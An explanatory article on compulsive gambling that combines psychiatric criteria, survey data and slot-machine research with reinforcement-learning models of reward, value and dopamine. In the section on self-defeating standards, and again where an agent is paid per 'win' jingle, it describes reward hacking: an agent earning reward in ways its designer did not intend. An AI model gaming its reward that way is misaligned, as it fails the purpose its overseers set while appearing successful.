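# Compulsive gambling and self-defeating reward seeking in learning agents

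## What is compulsive gambling, and why is it a puzzle for theories of learning?

Compulsive gambling is the everyday name for gambling disorder, a psychiatric condition in which a person keeps gambling despite the serious harm or distress it causes. Players of commercial games of chance lose money on average because the operator sets the odds to keep a share of the stakes. Most players lose a little and stop, but a small minority carry on through debt, broken relationships and repeated attempts to quit.

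Agents, which are computer programs that learn from rewards, sometimes develop a related problem. They settle into repetitive behaviour that defeats the purpose of their training. The mathematics behind these programs grew partly out of research on how animals learn, and neuroscientists now use it to study the brain. Researchers can therefore build a learning-based explanation of gambling into an agent and see whether the agent gambles.

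### Diagnosis and prevalence

Psychiatrists in the United States, and many elsewhere, diagnose the condition with the *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders* (DSM). The American Psychiatric Association's *Diagnostic Criteria for 312.31 Gambling Disorder* list nine signs. A person meets the definition by showing at least four of them within twelve months, provided that the gambling causes significant impairment or distress and that a manic episode does not explain it better. The signs are:

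1. needing to stake growing sums to reach the excitement the person is after
2. restlessness or irritability on trying to cut down or stop
3. repeated failed efforts to control, reduce or stop the gambling
4. frequent preoccupation with it, such as reliving old bets or working out how to fund new ones
5. gambling often when anxious, guilty, helpless or depressed
6. going back another day, after losing, to win the money back (loss chasing)
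7. lying to hide how much gambling goes on
8. endangering or losing an important relationship, a job, or a chance in education or career
9. relying on other people for money when gambling has led to desperate financial trouble

No item on the list specifies a sum of money. *Gambling Disorder*, the American Psychiatric Association's page for the public, explains that a person can have the disorder and still have plenty of money, because the core of the condition is harm, which includes lost time, sleep and relationships. The number of signs determines whether a case is mild, moderate or severe, according to *Psychiatric morbidity and gambling disorder*, a review of population surveys.

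These criteria date from the manual's fifth edition, published in 2013. Kaminski, Naik and Weiss (2026), in *Gambling Disorder*, advise doctors to use the 2022 text revision, which keeps the threshold of four. The World Health Organization's classification, the ICD-11, has a similar but shorter definition. *What Is Gambling Disorder?*, from the Turkish anti-addiction organisation Yeşilay, lists its three features: impaired control over gambling, a growing priority for gambling over other activities, and continuation or escalation despite bad consequences.

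The broadest estimate of how common compulsive gambling is comes from *The prevalence of gambling and problematic gambling* (Tran, Wardle and colleagues, 2024), which pooled 366 samples from representative surveys. It estimated that 46.2% of the world's adults had gambled in the past year and that 1.41% had gambled problematically (confidence interval 1.06% to 1.84%). Problematic gambling here means scoring above a cut-off on a questionnaire, without a clinical examination. The World Health Organization's *Gambling* (2024) puts gambling disorder at 1.2% of adults. The risk varies greatly with the game. Tran and colleagues found problematic gambling in 15.8% of adults who played online casino games or slots.

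National estimates of problem gambling depend heavily on the survey method. In the Gambling Commission's *Gambling Survey for Great Britain* for 2025, 2.4% of all adults, and 4.0% of those who had gambled in the past year, scored 8 or more out of 27 on a standard screening index, the range classed as problem gambling. Face-to-face surveys usually give lower figures. The Commission attributes a good part of the difference to people under-reporting their gambling problems to interviewers.

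Few of these people ever appear in medical records. Epic Research's *Gambling Disorder Diagnoses Have Risen More Than 60%* (2026) reports that in US states that have legalised sports betting, doctors recorded gambling disorder in 4.8 of every 100,000 adult patients in the first quarter of 2026, up from 3.0 in early 2018. A global rate of 1.41% would mean about 1,400 in every 100,000. Diagnoses over a quarter and survey answers about a year are different measures, but that can't explain an almost 300-fold gap, and Kaminski and colleagues describe the disorder as often underdiagnosed. Because so many cases are missed, the rise in diagnoses could reflect more alert doctors as well as more gambling.

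### An addiction without a drug

Until 2013 the DSM classed the condition, then called pathological gambling, as an impulse-control disorder. The fifth edition moved it into the same chapter as alcohol and drug addiction. Clark (2014), in *Disordered gambling*, summarises the reasons: people with gambling disorder report craving, tolerance (the need for ever larger amounts) and withdrawal, as drug users do; the conditions often occur in the same people; both are partly heritable; and tests of thinking and brain activity show similar changes. Tolerance and withdrawal, adapted from the criteria for drug addiction, are the first two signs on the diagnostic list. The fifth edition also lowered the number of signs needed for a diagnosis from five to four and dropped an item about illegal acts.

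The psychologist Nancy Petry weighed the arguments for and against classifying problem gambling with drug addiction, and *Illicit Drug Use and Problem Gambling* recounts those against. Gambling involves no substance. Drug users often feel relief once withdrawal has passed, whereas gamblers who stop still owe money. Gambling also doesn't cause many of the bodily harms that drugs do, and loss chasing has no real equivalent in drug use. Most of these objections concern the habit's later effects on a person, and the classification could be right despite them. Loss chasing is harder to accommodate, because if drug users do nothing like it, even a good theory of drug addiction will leave out part of what gamblers do.

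More recent evidence favours the reclassification, though not decisively. Vansteene, Poupon and colleagues (2026), in *Concordance between gambling disorder, alcohol use disorder, and other behavioural addictions*, took 75 factors that earlier reviews had examined in connection with gambling disorder, from personality traits to other psychiatric illnesses, and checked whether each was associated with alcohol use disorder in the same direction. Agreement was 92.2%, and the remainder was inconclusive. But every condition in the comparison was either an accepted addiction or a candidate for the label. Many psychiatric disorders share risk factors, so without a comparison to, say, depression, nobody can tell how much of the agreement is specific to addiction.

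Compulsive gambling also raises the question of how a behaviour can become addictive without a drug. Drugs of abuse directly stimulate the brain's reward system, including its release of the chemical messenger dopamine, whereas a bet supplies only an experience. Clark gives reasons not to make too much of this difference. A non-drug reward can evidently be more attractive than a drug. Rats given a choice between a lever for cocaine and a lever for sugar reliably choose sugar, even after long use of cocaine, and only about a tenth reliably prefer the drug.

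Clark also considers brain damage. Two early studies that scanned the whole brain found no significant change in grey matter in people with gambling disorder, though one of them found widespread losses in a matched group of heavy drinkers. A later study found larger volumes in two regions, and Clark thinks structural changes exist but seem minor compared with those in most drug addictions. For that reason, some researchers treat gambling disorder as the cleanest available case of addiction, because they can study it in brains that no drug has altered. Some people may well be more vulnerable from the start, but a vulnerable person still becomes a compulsive gambler through what happens at the table or the machine, which makes compulsive gambling a problem for theories of learning.

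### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is learning which actions to take from the rewards that follow them. The term covers both a kind of animal behaviour and a family of algorithms. *Reinforcement learning in the brain* (Niv, 2009) traces the field partly to engineering and partly to Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, who were inspired by experiments on conditioning in animals.

The theory describes a learner in a *state*, meaning its current situation. The learner takes an *action*, receives a *reward*, and finds itself in a new state. The reward is a single number, which is negative if the outcome is bad. For somebody at a slot machine, the state might be "seated at the machine with $20", the available actions might be "play" and "leave", and the reward might be the change in the player's money.

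A learner that looked only at the next reward would never study for an exam. The theory therefore works with *value*, the total future reward that the learner expects from a state or an action, with later rewards counted for less. If r₀ is the reward now, r₁ the reward one step later and so on, the value is the average, over everything that might happen, of

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

The *discount factor* γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1. If γ is 0.9, a dollar one step from now counts as 90 cents, and a dollar two steps away counts as 81 cents. Niv suggests thinking of it as either a constant interest rate or a constant chance at each step that the process ends and later rewards never arrive.

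No learner is born knowing these values. It has to estimate them from experience, and the simplest rule for doing so is

V ← V + α(r − V)

Here V is the current estimate, r is the reward just received, and the arrow means "replace the left side with the right". The difference r − V is the *prediction error*, the gap between the actual and expected reward. The *learning rate* α (alpha), a number between 0 and 1, sets how much of that gap is added to the estimate. Suppose V starts at 0, α is 0.1, and the first play brings a net gain of $2. The error is 2, and the estimate rises to 0.20. If the next play loses $1, the error is −1.20 and the estimate falls to 0.08. When the reward equals the estimate, the error is zero and the estimate stays the same.

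This rule handles one bet at a time. Most actions also lead somewhere, and the fuller version of the rule takes that into account:

V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

The learner has moved from state s to state s′. The prediction error, in the square brackets, is now the reward received plus the discounted value of the new state, minus the value of the old state. This lets value spread backwards to whatever comes before a reward. Suppose a gambler has learned to value sitting at the machine at 2. Walking through the casino door pays nothing, so r is 0, but it leads to the machine. With γ at 0.9, the error is 0 + 0.9 × 2 − 0, or 1.8, and with α at 0.1, the door gains a value of 0.18. Niv's example is money, which people learn to want because it leads to food, shelter and much else.

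The source of the reward also matters. *Extrinsic* reward, such as points or money, comes from the task or the designer. The agent generates *intrinsic* reward itself, for instance when it encounters something new, surprising or informative. The update rule is the same for both, because it uses only the reward's numerical value.

### The losing machine

Now consider a machine that takes $1 for each play and returns $3 on 30% of plays. A winning play leaves the player $2 better off and a losing one $1 worse off, so the average result is

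0.3 × 2 + 0.7 × (−1) = −0.10

or a loss of ten cents a play. Walking away is worth 0. A learner that simply averages its outcomes, which amounts to setting α to 1 on the first play, ½ on the second, ⅓ on the third and so on, will find its estimate approaching −0.10. (With a fixed α the estimate keeps wobbling around that figure instead of settling on it.) Since −0.10 is less than 0, the learner should leave.

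Luck can hide the average loss for a while. About 22% of players who stay for exactly 100 plays finish ahead, but after 1,000 plays only about 1% are ahead. Bad luck drives learners away early. For example, a simple learner might start with an estimate of 0, average its results accurately, and play until that average drops below zero. It has a 70% chance of losing the first play and quitting. If it wins, it stays until its winnings run out, which is bound to happen because it loses ten cents a play on average. This learner makes ten plays on average, ends exactly one dollar down, and never comes back, so it does not behave like a compulsive gambler.

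Impatience doesn't make playing worthwhile either. If the learner plans to play forever, the value of doing so is −$0.10/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. That is −$1 when γ is 0.9 and −$10 when γ is 0.99. A smaller γ shrinks the loss but never turns it into a gain, because the stake and the payout fall within the same play. Discounting could matter for later harms, such as debt or divorce, but this machine is a bad deal even without counting them.

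So persistent gambling must have another cause. Either something interferes with the learning, or the sum leaves something out. The example simplifies by putting wins and losses on a single scale, where a dollar lost cancels a dollar won. *Computational reinforcement learning, reward (and punishment), and dopamine in psychiatric disorders* (Liebenow, Jones and colleagues, 2022) cites evidence that the brain may learn from rewards and punishments through partly separate systems. If so, a loss need not cancel an equal win.

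A more basic omission is that a gambler's inner reward need not be money. In the Gambling Commission's *Gambling Survey for Great Britain*, 84% of past-year gamblers said they gambled at least sometimes for the chance of a big win, 69% because it was fun, 57% to make money and 53% because it was exciting. If the fun of each play is worth 15 cents to someone, the play as a whole is worth 5 cents, and staying at the machine is the right choice. Similarly, a ticket buyer who values a tiny chance of a fortune at more than its average payout is not making an arithmetic mistake.

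Enjoyment probably explains a good deal of ordinary gambling. It is less satisfactory as an explanation of gambling disorder, because a theorist can justify any behaviour by proposing a large enough inner reward, and a theory that fits any behaviour makes no predictions. Niv suggests that when animals depart from the predictions of a model of optimal choice, they may be working under some limit on what their brains can compute, or they may be optimising something other than what the model assumes. Deciding between these possibilities requires evidence about the reward that doesn't come from the behaviour itself. The survey gives some reason to doubt that enjoyment is the reward. Asked how they felt about the last time they gambled, 42% of past-year gamblers gave it a positive rating, 36% a neutral one and 22% a negative one.

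### Self-defeating by what standard?

Whether the player at the losing machine is defeating anything depends on what counts as success, and there are at least three reasonable answers.

The narrowest standard is the agent's own reward. By this standard, a loop is self-defeating if the agent could get more of the reward it learns from by doing something else. Staying at the machine is therefore self-defeating for a learner whose reward is money, but not for one that gets 15 cents' worth of fun from every play.

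An artificial agent also has a designer, who built it for some purpose. Suppose an engineer wants a program to end the day with as much money as possible, but carelessly awards it a point for each play. The program plays until the money is gone, earning as many points as it can while failing completely at what the engineer wanted. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means earning high reward in a way the designer did not intend. Human gamblers have no designer in this sense, but the games do, and a player who cannot stop suits the operator's purpose well. According to the World Health Organization, people who gamble at harmful levels generate around 60% of gambling revenue.

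Another standard is a person's considered interests, meaning what they would want on reflection, once they knew the facts and the excitement had passed. This standard is the closest to the diagnosis, because someone who has repeatedly tried to stop has already judged the habit to be bad, even if each bet is still rewarding. In Britain, the Gambling Commission found that 47.3% of past-year gamblers in the problem range of the screening index had sought some form of support because of their gambling, compared with 0.8% of those who scored zero. Considered interests are hard to measure, and relatives or doctors can mistake their own disapproval for the gambler's. No one has shown that a program has considered interests, and if it has none, the relevant interests are those of the people its behaviour affects.

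The same behaviour can pass one of these tests and fail another. Someone who gambles for the thrill might get plenty of inner reward while ruining a life they care about more. An engineer can read an agent's reward from its code and work out whether a loop earns less of it than the alternatives. With a person, researchers have to infer the reward from choices, reports and brain activity, so it is much harder to establish that gambling earns a gambler less reward than the alternatives than to establish that it harms them.

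Researchers have proposed many further causes to explain why a gambler keeps playing a losing machine. Some are features of the games, such as payouts at unpredictable times, losses that look almost like wins, and small payouts that come with lights and music even though the player has lost money. Others involve learning itself, including the brain's dopamine signals, a big early win, overestimates of reward, old habits that fade slowly, and an appetite for novelty or uncertainty for its own sake. Still others involve gamblers' beliefs about chance, the urge to win back losses, impulsiveness, and distress that gambling briefly relieves.

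## Which features of gambling games keep people playing?

The losing machine in the previous section has only a stake, a chance of winning and a prize. A commercial slot machine adds spinning reels, songs and flashing symbols to the same kind of bet, and a player can repeat it hundreds of times an hour. Psychologists have suspected since the 1950s that such features keep people playing, but their experiments support this much better for some features than for others.

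### Reward schedules

A reward schedule is the rule that determines which responses earn a reward. In the 1950s, the psychologists B. F. Skinner and Charles Ferster worked out how the main schedules affect the behaviour of laboratory animals. Ratio schedules base rewards on the number of responses, while interval schedules reward the first response after a certain time has passed.

| Schedule | Response that earns the reward | Typical behaviour of animals |
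|---|---|---|
| Fixed ratio | Every tenth, for example | A pause after each reward, then fast responding until the next |
| Variable or random ratio | One in ten on average, unpredictably | Fast, steady responding with little pausing |
| Fixed interval | The first after one minute, for example | Very slow responding after a reward, speeding up as the minute runs out |
| Variable interval | The first after an unpredictable time | Steady responding at a moderate rate |

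Animals generally respond faster on ratio schedules than on interval schedules. A pigeon that pecks twice as fast on a ratio schedule gets twice as much food, while on an interval schedule the required wait between rewards limits how much it can get.

A slot machine runs on a random-ratio schedule, which means that each play has the same fixed probability of paying out. According to Pisklak, Yong and Spetch (2019) in *The Near-Miss Effect in Slot Machines*, a random number generator inside the machine runs through about 4.3 billion values at roughly 1,000 a second. Each bet takes the value that comes up at that moment, and earlier plays don't affect the result.

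Slot machines use a random-ratio schedule, in which every play has the same chance of winning. People often call this a variable-ratio schedule, but on a variable-ratio schedule the experimenter fixes the sequence of rewarded and unrewarded responses in advance. Suppose the number of responses needed for a reward varies evenly between 1 and 9, averaging 5. After eight unrewarded responses, the ninth is certain to be rewarded. On a random-ratio schedule with a one-in-five chance of reward, the chance is still one in five after twenty losses in a row. The feeling that a win is due, which would be correct on that variable-ratio schedule, is therefore a mistake at a slot machine.

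It is less clear how much the schedule itself affects human gamblers. The gambling studies below mostly compare different outcomes within random-ratio games, so they can't separate the effect of the schedule from that of the game's other features. Pisklak and colleagues recruited 296 psychology students for a simple game in which each play cost 5 cents and one play in five paid 40 cents. The students gained 3 cents a play on average and could cash out whenever they liked, yet 40% of them left within the first 300 plays. For those who stayed, the wins then stopped without warning, and many of them made more than 100 further plays, losing money each time. Animals, too, are slower to give up after intermittent rewards. The sums were tiny and few of these students can have been serious gamblers, but the early departures suggest that unpredictable payment isn't enough by itself to keep people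 playing.

### Near misses

A near miss is a losing outcome that looks close to a win, such as two cherries and a lemon on a machine that pays for three cherries. Near misses are useful in games of skill. A basketball player whose shot hits the rim learns something about how to take the next one, but a near miss on a slot machine doesn't help the player predict the next spin.

Skinner proposed in 1953 that near misses keep people playing even though they are losses. A sight that regularly comes with a reward can become rewarding itself, which psychologists call conditional reinforcement. A near miss shows the player most of what appears on a win, so it may be rewarding too.

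Pisklak and colleagues acknowledge considerable evidence that near misses affect players' heart rate, brain activity and skin conductance, a measure of sweating that rises with arousal. In *The Effect of Losses Disguised as Wins and Near Misses*, Barton, Yazdani and colleagues (2017) reviewed four studies of how near misses affect the perception of winning. In two of them, players reported significantly more wins when they experienced near misses. In another, by Dymond and colleagues, two separate groups of players rated near misses as closer to a win than to a loss. Near misses also came with more activity in brain regions that respond to wins. Players with more of this activity tended to score higher on a gambling questionnaire, and Dymond and colleagues took this as evidence that near misses help to maintain problem gambling. Pisklak and colleagues object that the study, like several others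 of its kind, never measured whether near misses affected how people gambled. An aroused player may simply be frustrated, and frustration might make people stop playing.

Two much-cited experiments measured how long people keep playing. In one, from 2001, Kassinove and Schare had people play a simulated four-reel machine on which near misses came up on 15%, 30% or 45% of plays. After 50 plays, both wins and near misses stopped, and people made an average of 5.9, 10.3 and 6.7 more plays, respectively. Researchers still cite 30% as the most effective rate, for example in *Investigating Outcome Types and Betting Strategies in Roulette*. But the standard deviation in the 30% group was 11.5, which is more than the average, so a few very persistent people could have produced the higher result. The experiment also counted plays only after the near misses had stopped, which is an odd way to test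 whether near misses keep people playing.

The other experiment, by Côté and colleagues in 2003, avoided that oddity. Participants first had 48 plays with 9 wins and 12 near misses. The wins then stopped for everyone, and people who still saw near misses played significantly longer than people who didn't. Pisklak and colleagues criticized the design because a near miss had come just before every win in the first 48 plays. Unlike on an ordinary slot machine, a near miss therefore meant a 75% chance of winning on the next play, and players who took encouragement from it had learned a real pattern.

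Attempts to repeat these findings have mostly failed. Only one of three experiments by Ghezzi and colleagues found that the rate of near misses affected persistence, and in that experiment people persisted most at a rate of 66%. Records of 36 people playing electronic roulette in a casino showed no sign that near misses led to more bets or longer play.

Pisklak and colleagues also ran a more tightly controlled test. Eight pigeons pecked at a key, and three circles then lit up from left to right or stayed dark. Three red circles meant food, which came on 20% of trials. After fifteen sessions the food stopped, and near misses (red, red, dark) replaced the wins in one condition and "far misses" (dark, red, red) in the other. The birds averaged 613 pecks with near misses and 784 with far misses. With blue circles in place of dark ones, the averages were 678 and 573. The two differences were in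 opposite directions, and neither was statistically significant. The type of miss also made no significant difference to the students described above, who went through the same comparison once their wins had stopped.

A far miss also shows two of the three winning circles, so if near misses work by generally resembling a win, far misses might work just as well, and comparing the two might not reveal the effect. In a further experiment, another eight pigeons learned that a circle of a certain colour meant food, and they directed about 99% of their pecks at the two signals to that one. After the food stopped, they did not keep responding longer if this circle followed 80% of their responses than if it followed 20%. If even a clear signal of food doesn't prolong responding without food, the test could easily overlook an effect that near misses have in ordinary play, when wins still occur. Pisklak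 and colleagues likewise question the famous positive results, which came from the same kind of test.

Near misses excite people, but the evidence that they keep people playing is weak. Much popular writing about slot machines treats this effect on continued play as settled.

### Losses disguised as wins

Many modern slot machines let a player bet on several lines at once. A line is a path across the reels that pays when the symbols on it match. If one line pays a little and the others pay nothing, the player often gets back less than the total stake, but the machine still flashes the matching symbols, plays its winning sounds and counts up the payout. Researchers call this a loss disguised as a win.

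*Losses disguised as wins in modern multi-line video slot machines* (Dixon, Harrigan and colleagues, 2010) used the design documents of the game Lucky Larry's Lobstermania to work through all 259,440,000 possible outcomes.

| Lines played | True wins | Losses disguised as wins | Plain losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.1% | 0.0% | 94.9% |
| 6 | 8.7% | 10.7% | 80.6% |
| 15 | 14.2% | 18.4% | 67.4% |

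Someone who plays one line on a slot machine sees the winning display about once in twenty spins. With fifteen lines, it appears on about one spin in three, but more than half of these apparent wins are disguised losses, meaning the player loses money on the spin. Harrigan, Dixon and colleagues (2022) use a simplified theoretical machine to show that this pattern follows from the design of multi-line games. Designers know about the effect, and one told the anthropologist Natasha Dow Schüll that "positive reinforcement hides loss".

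Dixon and colleagues gave novices $200 to play on a real Lobstermania machine at $3.75 a spin. In the 40 novices whose skin conductance they could analyse, disguised losses and true wins produced similar responses, both larger than those to plain losses. But heart rate slowed most after true wins, which come with more symbols and sounds.

Dixon, Stange and colleagues (2017), in *Dark Flow, Depression and Multiline Slot Machine Play*, describe a later experiment from their laboratory that isolated the effect more neatly. It compared a 2-cent payout in a game with a 1-cent stake, where it was a gain of 1 cent, with the same payout in a game with a 20-cent stake, where it was a loss of 18 cents. Players usually wait longer before the next spin after a reward than after a loss, but here they waited about equally long after both payouts.

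Sounds are part of the reason people keep playing. In *Measuring Gamblers' Behaviour*, Scarfe, Stange and Dixon (2020) played a negative sound after both losses disguised as wins and ordinary losses. Players' pauses after disguised losses became more like those after ordinary losses, and players gave lower estimates of how often they had won. The payouts were the same, so the change in sound must have altered how players interpreted the outcome.

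Disguised losses added to the appeal of a profitable slot game in one experiment, but there was little sign that they made a losing game attractive. Graydon, Stange and Dixon (2018), in *Losses Disguised as Wins Affect Game Selection on Multiline Slots*, let 33 students divide 100 spins among four games. Two games paid back 115% of the stakes and two paid back 85%. One game in each pair had 14 disguised losses per 100 spins, and the other had none but had larger wins to make up the difference. Afterwards, 58% of the students chose to continue with the profitable game that had disguised losses, and 24% chose the profitable game without them. Of the two losing games, the students rated the one with disguised losses slightly worse, but the difference was not statistically significant.

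Whether disguised losses make people play longer matters more for compulsive gambling. Graydon and colleagues cite their own experiment, in which players facing an endless losing streak kept playing significantly longer when the streak contained a moderate number of disguised losses than when it contained only a few. They also cite records from real machines, which show that players were more likely to continue after a disguised loss than after a plain one. A disguised loss leaves the player with more money for the next spin than a plain loss does, which could explain some of this persistence. Still, the evidence that disguised losses prolong play is better than the evidence that near misses do.

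### Speed and absorption

Slot machine players spin about once every three to six seconds. The losing machine costs a player ten cents a play on average, which comes to about $60 an hour at one bet every six seconds and about $120 at one every three. A faster game can therefore do more harm without being any more attractive.

Fast play may also make a game more attractive. In *Winning and losing in online gambling*, Chen, Doekemeijer and colleagues (2022) summarise earlier research as showing that people find faster games more exciting and harder to stop, especially people with gambling problems. A fast game also leaves little time between a result and the next bet, whereas a lottery player may wait days for a result.

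After long fieldwork among gamblers and machine designers in Las Vegas, Schüll reported that many regular players don't describe winning as their goal. They want to reach what they call the zone, a state of absorption in which everything outside the game stops mattering. Psychologists use *flow* to mean complete absorption in an activity, usually a worthwhile one such as climbing or playing music. Dixon and colleagues call the slot machine version "dark flow".

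Their 2017 study tested it on regular slot players in a Canadian casino, 136 of whom they could include in the analysis. Everyone made 250 spins on a one-line game and 250 on a twenty-line game, in varying order. Both games cost 20 cents a spin and returned 92.4% of the stakes. The one-line game paid something on only 13 spins, while the twenty-line game paid something on 82, of which 49 were disguised losses. About 76% of the players preferred the twenty-line game. Players also answered questions about whether they had lost track of time or forgotten everything around them. Those with higher scores on a standard index of gambling problems reported more absorption, with a correlation of 0.57 for the twenty-line game and 0.49 for the one-line game. (A correlation of 0 means no relation, and 1 means a perfect one.)

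*Contrasting Mind-Wandering, (Dark) Flow, and Affect* (Kruger, Dixon and colleagues, 2021), a follow-up with 110 casino gamblers, found weaker effects. The researchers interrupted play every 50 spins to ask people what they were thinking about. In their first game, people playing twenty lines were thinking about the game at 4.3 of the 6 interruptions, and those playing one line at 3.3. But average absorption barely differed between the games, at 1.42 and 1.32 on a scale from 0 to 4, and its correlation with gambling problems fell to about 0.2. Kruger and colleagues suggest, plausibly, that the interruptions broke the players' absorption.

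Frequent small payouts seem to hold players' attention, and players clearly prefer games that provide them. These studies can't show whether absorption leads to gambling problems. People who already gamble heavily may become absorbed more easily, and people who want to escape low mood may be drawn to both gambling and absorption. In the 2017 study, absorption correlated with symptoms of depression almost as strongly as with gambling problems, but the follow-up found no such link.

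### Loss chasing in real play

Loss chasing can happen within a session, when a losing player keeps playing or raises the stake, or between sessions, when the player returns another day to get even. The diagnostic criteria mention only chasing between sessions, which is the sign people report most often. Both forms look rather different in betting records.

Chen and colleagues studied chasing within a session by analysing more than 10 million rounds of an online dice game played by 2,713 people. Players were more likely to stop after a loss than after a win. Among heavily involved players, the chance of stopping was 1.24 times its usual level after a loss and 0.17 times that level after a win. Some of this gap probably arises because players who run out of money always do so on a loss. Stakes rose by only about half a cent on average after wins and did not rise after losses.

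The exception was that players made their first move in the next round more quickly after a loss than after a win. Chen and colleagues read this as a possible urge to keep going. Players could equally have been slowing down after wins, as animals pause after a reward. The effect was also smaller in the heavily involved players, even though they would be the most likely to chase losses.

Laboratory results match the data on stopping. *Chasing among older-aged gamblers* randomly assigned people to win, lose or get a neutral result before they decided whether to continue, and the result had no effect on their choice. Most earlier experiments had similar results. Chen and colleagues mention three studies in which people with more severe gambling problems played longer overall, but recent wins and losses did not affect when they stopped.

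*Between-session chasing of losses and wins in an online eCasino*, by Zhang, Rights and colleagues (2024), is the largest of these studies on chasing between sessions. It examined 1.9 million sessions by 15,544 customers of British Columbia's official gambling website and measured how long people took to return, comparing each person's results with that person's own average. When slot players lost one standard deviation more than they usually did in a losing session, they took about 9% longer to come back. When they won one standard deviation more than usual in a winning session, they came back about 7% sooner. Earlier studies of casinos found the same pattern. Roulette was the only game in which people came back sooner after larger losses, by about 5%, and Zhang and colleagues say that this finding needs replication.

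On average, then, gamblers chase wins. This is compatible with the clinical picture, because most of a website's customers do not have gambling disorder, and an average can hide a minority who behave in the opposite way. The time to return also doesn't measure motive. Someone who loses everything, waits two weeks for payday and then tries to win it all back would count in these data as a person who does not chase losses. Zhang and colleagues suggest that lack of money may explain why gamblers return more slowly after losing, and that linking gambling records to bank records could test this.

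Other measures may detect loss chasing better. Auer and Griffiths (2022), in *An Empirical Attempt to Operationalize Chasing Losses in Gambling*, tested five on accounts at a European online casino. The most sensitive was the share of sessions in which a player deposited more than once, which identifies people who lose their money and immediately add more.

### What a standard agent would do

Many of these features would not affect a reinforcement-learning agent that maximises expected reward. The losing machine returns $3 on 30% of plays, while another machine might return exactly 90 cents every time. Both lose the player an average of ten cents a play, so the agent would value them equally and play neither.

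The timing of rewards matters to an agent that discounts the future. Suppose it works for food, with no stake, and multiplies a reward by 0.9 for each response it has to wait. If every tenth response earns a meal, then just after one meal the next is worth 0.9⁹, or about 0.39 of a meal now. If each response has a one-in-ten chance of earning one, the next meal is worth about 0.53 on average, because some meals come early and are discounted little. The agent therefore has a good reason to prefer the random schedule at that point. The low value just after a reward also fits the pause that animals make on a fixed-ratio schedule. However, playing the losing machine is still worse than not playing, whatever the discount factor.

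The features of real games can therefore affect such an agent only through its reward, its estimates or its view of its situation. Disguised losses are the simplest case. A Lobstermania spin, for example, can cost $3.75 and pay back $1.25. If the agent's reward is the change in its balance, it gets −$2.50 for that spin and the sounds are irrelevant. If a careless designer uses the machine's "win" counter as the reward instead, the agent gets +$1.25. An agent rewarded for each winning jingle would learn to play all fifteen lines. The experiments with altered sounds suggest that people's inner reward also depends partly on the celebratory sounds.

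Speed multiplies whatever the agent gains or loses on each bet. Making a losing machine faster makes it worse for an agent that learns from money, but better for one that gets 15 cents' worth of fun from each ten-cent loss, at least if the fun doesn't wear off. Absorption might affect what the agent knows about its situation. An agent with no information about the time or its total losses can't consider them when deciding whether to leave, and a deeply absorbed player may be in a similar position.

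Near misses could affect an agent's value estimates if the agent generalises between outcomes that look alike. Most modern agents have to generalise because they meet too many situations to learn a separate value for each. Suppose a $1 bet pays $4 when three red circles appear and, as in the pigeon experiment, three appear on 20% of plays, two on 60% and one on 20%. The bet returns 80 cents on average, a loss of 20 cents.

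Now suppose an agent estimates the payout by multiplying the number of red circles in the display by a single learned number. The number that minimizes the average squared error is about 0.55, so the agent values three circles at $1.64, two at $1.09 and one at $0.55. A display with two circles never pays anything, but the agent gives it part of the win's value because it looks like a win. If the agent judges the bet by the displays it leads to, as the fuller update rule in the previous section does, it expects $1.09 back for its dollar, so it keeps playing and loses an average of 20 cents per bet.

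This mistake is easy to remove. If the agent can also learn a constant to add to every estimate, the best fit becomes $2.80 for three circles, $0.80 for two and −$1.20 for one. The agent still overvalues two circles, but its errors now cancel out, and it correctly expects 80 cents from the bet. An agent with a separate estimate for each display would learn that two circles are worth nothing, as would a flexible neural network with enough experience. An agent that learned the value of betting directly from its winnings would never make the mistake.

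The middle case, where the display gets credit but the bet doesn't, resembles a result in rats. Pisklak and colleagues describe an experiment by Winstanley and colleagues in which rats pressed one lever to start a slot-machine-like game and another to collect food if they had won. Pressing the collect lever after a loss led to a time penalty. The more a losing display looked like a win, the more often the rats tried to collect. But when the rewards stopped, rats that had seen near misses did not keep starting new games for longer than rats that hadn't. If human players also give credit to the display but not the bet, that might explain why near misses excite them without clearly prolonging their play.

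A simple learner does the opposite of chasing losses. Its estimate of the game falls after a loss and rises after a win, so it is more likely to quit after losing than after winning. Most of the betting records show roughly this pattern, although having less money to spend after a loss and more after a win would also produce it. To chase losses, an agent has to keep track of how far behind it is, and its reward has to depend on that amount. For example, if there is a large enough bonus for breaking even by the end of the day, an agent that is $10 down near closing time does best to stake $10 on a single even-odds bet, and one that is $20 down does best to stake $20. Language models may instead pick up loss chasing from the human writing about gambling in their training data.

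## What does dopamine research explain about gambling?

Dopamine seems to help update estimates of value, so a distorted dopamine signal could make a person overvalue an activity that they would otherwise give up. Neuroscientists have turned this idea into a precise theory of drug addiction. The theory is harder to apply to gambling, because gambling doesn't put a drug into the brain.

### Dopamine and prediction error

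In the early 1990s, Wolfram Schultz and his team recorded the activity of dopamine neurons in monkeys. The neurons fired a burst when a monkey unexpectedly got fruit juice. Once the monkey had learned that a light came before the juice, the neurons fired when the light came on instead of when the juice arrived. If the juice then failed to arrive, they paused at the moment it was due.

Read Montague and colleagues pointed out in 1996 that the prediction error of reinforcement learning behaves in the same way. If the juice is worth 1 and there is no discounting, the first squirt produces an error of 1. After training, the monkey expects 1 by the time the juice comes, so the error is 1 − 1, or 0. The light comes without warning and moves the monkey from a state worth about 0 to a state worth 1, so the error of 1 now occurs at the light. If the juice doesn't come, the error is 0 − 1, or −1.

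A prediction error is different from pleasure. Redish (2021), in *Addiction from a Computational Perspective*, gives the example of a soda machine that delivers exactly the soda you paid for. You still enjoy the drink, but there is no prediction error to learn from.

Dopamine neurons match the theory less well after bad outcomes. Liebenow and colleagues point out that these neurons fire only about four times a second at rest. Their firing rate can rise much higher after a good outcome but can't fall below zero after a bad one, so it is unclear how a pause in firing could distinguish a small loss from a disastrous one. In rodents, some dopamine neurons even become more active after a punishment.

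At a slot machine, the errors never stop. Someone who has correctly learned that the losing machine from the first section is worth −$0.10 a play gets an error of +2.10 from each win and −0.90 from each loss. Wins come on 30% of plays, so the average error is

0.3 × 2.10 + 0.7 × (−0.90) = 0

Every win should therefore produce a burst of dopamine, even after thousands of plays. But the bursts don't raise the estimate in the long run, because the losses cancel their effect. Dopamine can therefore explain why unpredictable wins keep someone playing a losing game only if something upsets this balance.

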